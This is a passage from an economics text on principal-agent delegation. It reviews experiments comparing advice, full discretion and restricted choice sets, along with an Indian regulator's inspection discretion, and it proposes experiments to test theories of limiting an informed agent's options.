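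In the other game, the only equilibrium with advice was babbling, and delegation was better for the principal. In the uniform example, this happens when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.289. Principals now chose delegation significantly more often than advice, but a fair number still kept the decision. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected the agent to be less calculating than the theory assumes. The agents' behaviour matched this expectation, since their messages did convey some information.

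Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, let the principal limit the agent's choice as well, in an experiment with 466 subjects in Amsterdam. The principal and the agent have to choose project A, B or C, and only the agent knows which is best. With probability q their interests agree, and each project is equally likely to be the right one for both of them. Otherwise their interests conflict, and the principal earns 120 from A and 10 from C, the agent earns the reverse, and B is a compromise that pays each of them 80. The experiment varies how often the two parties disagree, while in the uniform example β measures how much they disagree in every state.

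When principals had to rely on advice, agents almost always told the truth if interests agreed. If interests conflicted, agents admitted it or declined to advise in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases, and otherwise claimed that B or C was best for both. Even when q was 0.4, where the simplest theory predicts that messages are uninformative, agents remained honest if interests agreed, and principals still followed their advice fairly often.

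Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain how a few trusting principals could produce this result. Suppose that B is best for both, but the agent expects most principals to choose A whatever he says. He loses nothing by saying "B", and he earns 100 if he meets a principal who believes him. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to be honest when interests agree. General honesty does not seem to explain the result. In a separate task with a strong temptation to lie, 34 per cent of agents always told the truth, but few of them did so in the main game when interests conflicted.

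The form of the message had some effect. With q at 0.6, agents who could only make statements about the facts were open about a conflict 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for those who could only recommend a project. With q at 0.4, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. A politician who wants honest advice may do slightly better by asking her adviser what the surveys found rather than which subsidy he recommends.

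Given a free choice, principals kept the decision and asked for advice between 63 and 71 per cent of the time. Keeping the decision was a less obvious mistake here than in the card game. In theory, when q is 0.6, advice can earn the principal about 5 points more than the best limits, because she does not always follow a recommendation of C and this uncertainty restrains the agent. When q is 0.75, the advantage is less than 2 points. When the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn, advice did significantly better than delegation only when q was 0.6.

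### How principals limit an informed agent

The same experiment tests whether principals set tighter limits when the agent's interests diverge further from theirs. The best limits can be calculated from the payoffs if the agent always picks the permitted project that earns him the most.

| Chance that interests agree (q) | Principal's payoff if she permits all three | If she forbids C | If she permits only A | Principals who permitted three / two / one |
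|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 66% / 29% / 5% |
| 0.60 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 14% / 64% / 23% |
| 0.40 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 13% / 45% / 42% |

*Expected payoffs in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's game, and the limits that principals set when they had to delegate.*

Principals adjusted in the right direction, permitting an average of 2.6 projects when interests usually agreed and 1.7 when they usually conflicted. When q was 0.75 or 0.6, the most common choice was also the best one. When q was 0.4, many principals permitted two projects, which was too many and in theory would lose them about 9 points out of 83.

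When principals permitted two projects, they almost always forbade C, which the agent would choose against their interests, and left the middle option, B, open. This agrees with the theory for an informed agent, in which the principal should set a cap but leave no gap in the middle. Forbidding B would have been a poor choice in this game anyway, because an informed agent sometimes needs B and B is also the compromise when interests conflict. With q at 0.6, a principal who forbade B would expect only 40 points.

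Principals also delegated more often when they could set limits. In the second wave of sessions, principals first chose between advice and delegation with limits, and delegated 35 per cent of the time with q at 0.6 and 29 per cent with q at 0.4. When they later chose between advice and full discretion, these figures fell to 15 and 6 per cent. Every principal faced the choices in this order, so experience may explain some of the fall.

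Limits on the agent's choices could backfire if he resented them. Earlier experiments, in which the agent had no private information, found that people sometimes respond to control by doing less for the person who controls them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof looked for this in cases where C was best for both but the principal had forbidden it. The agent could then choose B, which paid each of them 10, or spite her by choosing A, which paid neither anything. Agents chose A in only 3 to 10 per cent of these cases. Full discretion earned the principal a little goodwill. When interests conflicted, agents with a free choice usually chose C, and picked the compromise in 13 to 24 per cent of cases.

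The agent always knew the right project at no cost, so these results are about how agents use information and cannot show whether a limit makes an agent learn more or less.

### Environmental inspections in India

Organisations do not assign authority at random, which is a problem for field studies of discretion that laboratory experiments avoid. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an Indian environmental regulator that normally chooses which industrial plants to inspect. For a treatment group of plants, the experiment doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

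The researchers suspected that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. They used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chooses its targets and how plants respond. They estimate that when the regulator chooses freely, half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may receive ten. Duflo and colleagues calculate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group. The costs of regulation fall mainly on extreme polluters, which random visits are less likely to find.

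This supports the oldest argument for delegation, that the person with local knowledge should be free to act on it. But the threefold figure compares discretion with inspecting plants at random. A legislature that took the decision away from the regulator could write a better rule, such as requiring more visits to plants in the dirtiest industries, and the advantage of discretion over that rule would be smaller. The figure also comes from simulations with the estimated model, while the experiment directly measured only the effect of the additional random inspections.

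Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator, despite its considerable freedom to choose targets, knows little about how much each plant pollutes, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This does not contradict the theory, in which an agent with authority stops learning too soon. But the study did not measure the regulator's bias, or vary its freedom in a way that would show how freedom affects the effort to learn.

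### Predictions without a direct test

Ball and Gao's two most distinctive predictions appear not to have been tested directly. They predict that a principal should forbid the decisions around the one a biased agent would favour without information, and that she can gain by choosing a slightly biased agent over an unbiased one. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (June 2026) review the related experiments. Those in which the agent has to work for his information follow Aghion and Tirole, and examine whether the principal keeps authority or monitors the agent closely. The review describes none in which she limits his options and he also has to pay for information. Brandts and Cooper (2025) compare a manager's control with delegation in a coordination problem, where the difficulty is getting agents to reveal information they already hold.

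Szalay's example with three states would make a simple first experiment. When learning costs 5 points, the theory predicts that an agent will learn only if the medium subsidy is forbidden. An experimenter could forbid it for half of the pairs and count how many agents in each half pay for the information. If people with authority search harder than the theory predicts, as they did in the card game, some agents would pay even without the ban, and its effect would look smaller.

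The same behaviour would also weaken the case for a gap in practice. For an unbiased agent, the gap is meant to correct a shortage of effort, but agents with authority in the card game chose efforts 10 to 23 points higher than predicted. In the uniform example with a bias of 0.1 and research costs of κ = 1/12, the best list raises the chance of success by only 9 points. The part of the gap that corrects a biased agent's uninformed guess would be less affected, although an agent who searched harder would need it less often.

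The gain from a slightly biased agent would be much harder to detect. In the uniform example it is at most about 2 per cent of the principal's loss. Principals in the card game who kept authority when they should have delegated earned about 20 per cent less than the theory predicts for a principal who keeps authority. An experimenter could remove the principal's mistakes by setting the list for her. The experimenter could also test first whether an agent whose research has failed accepts the lower edge of the gap, as Ball and Gao assume.
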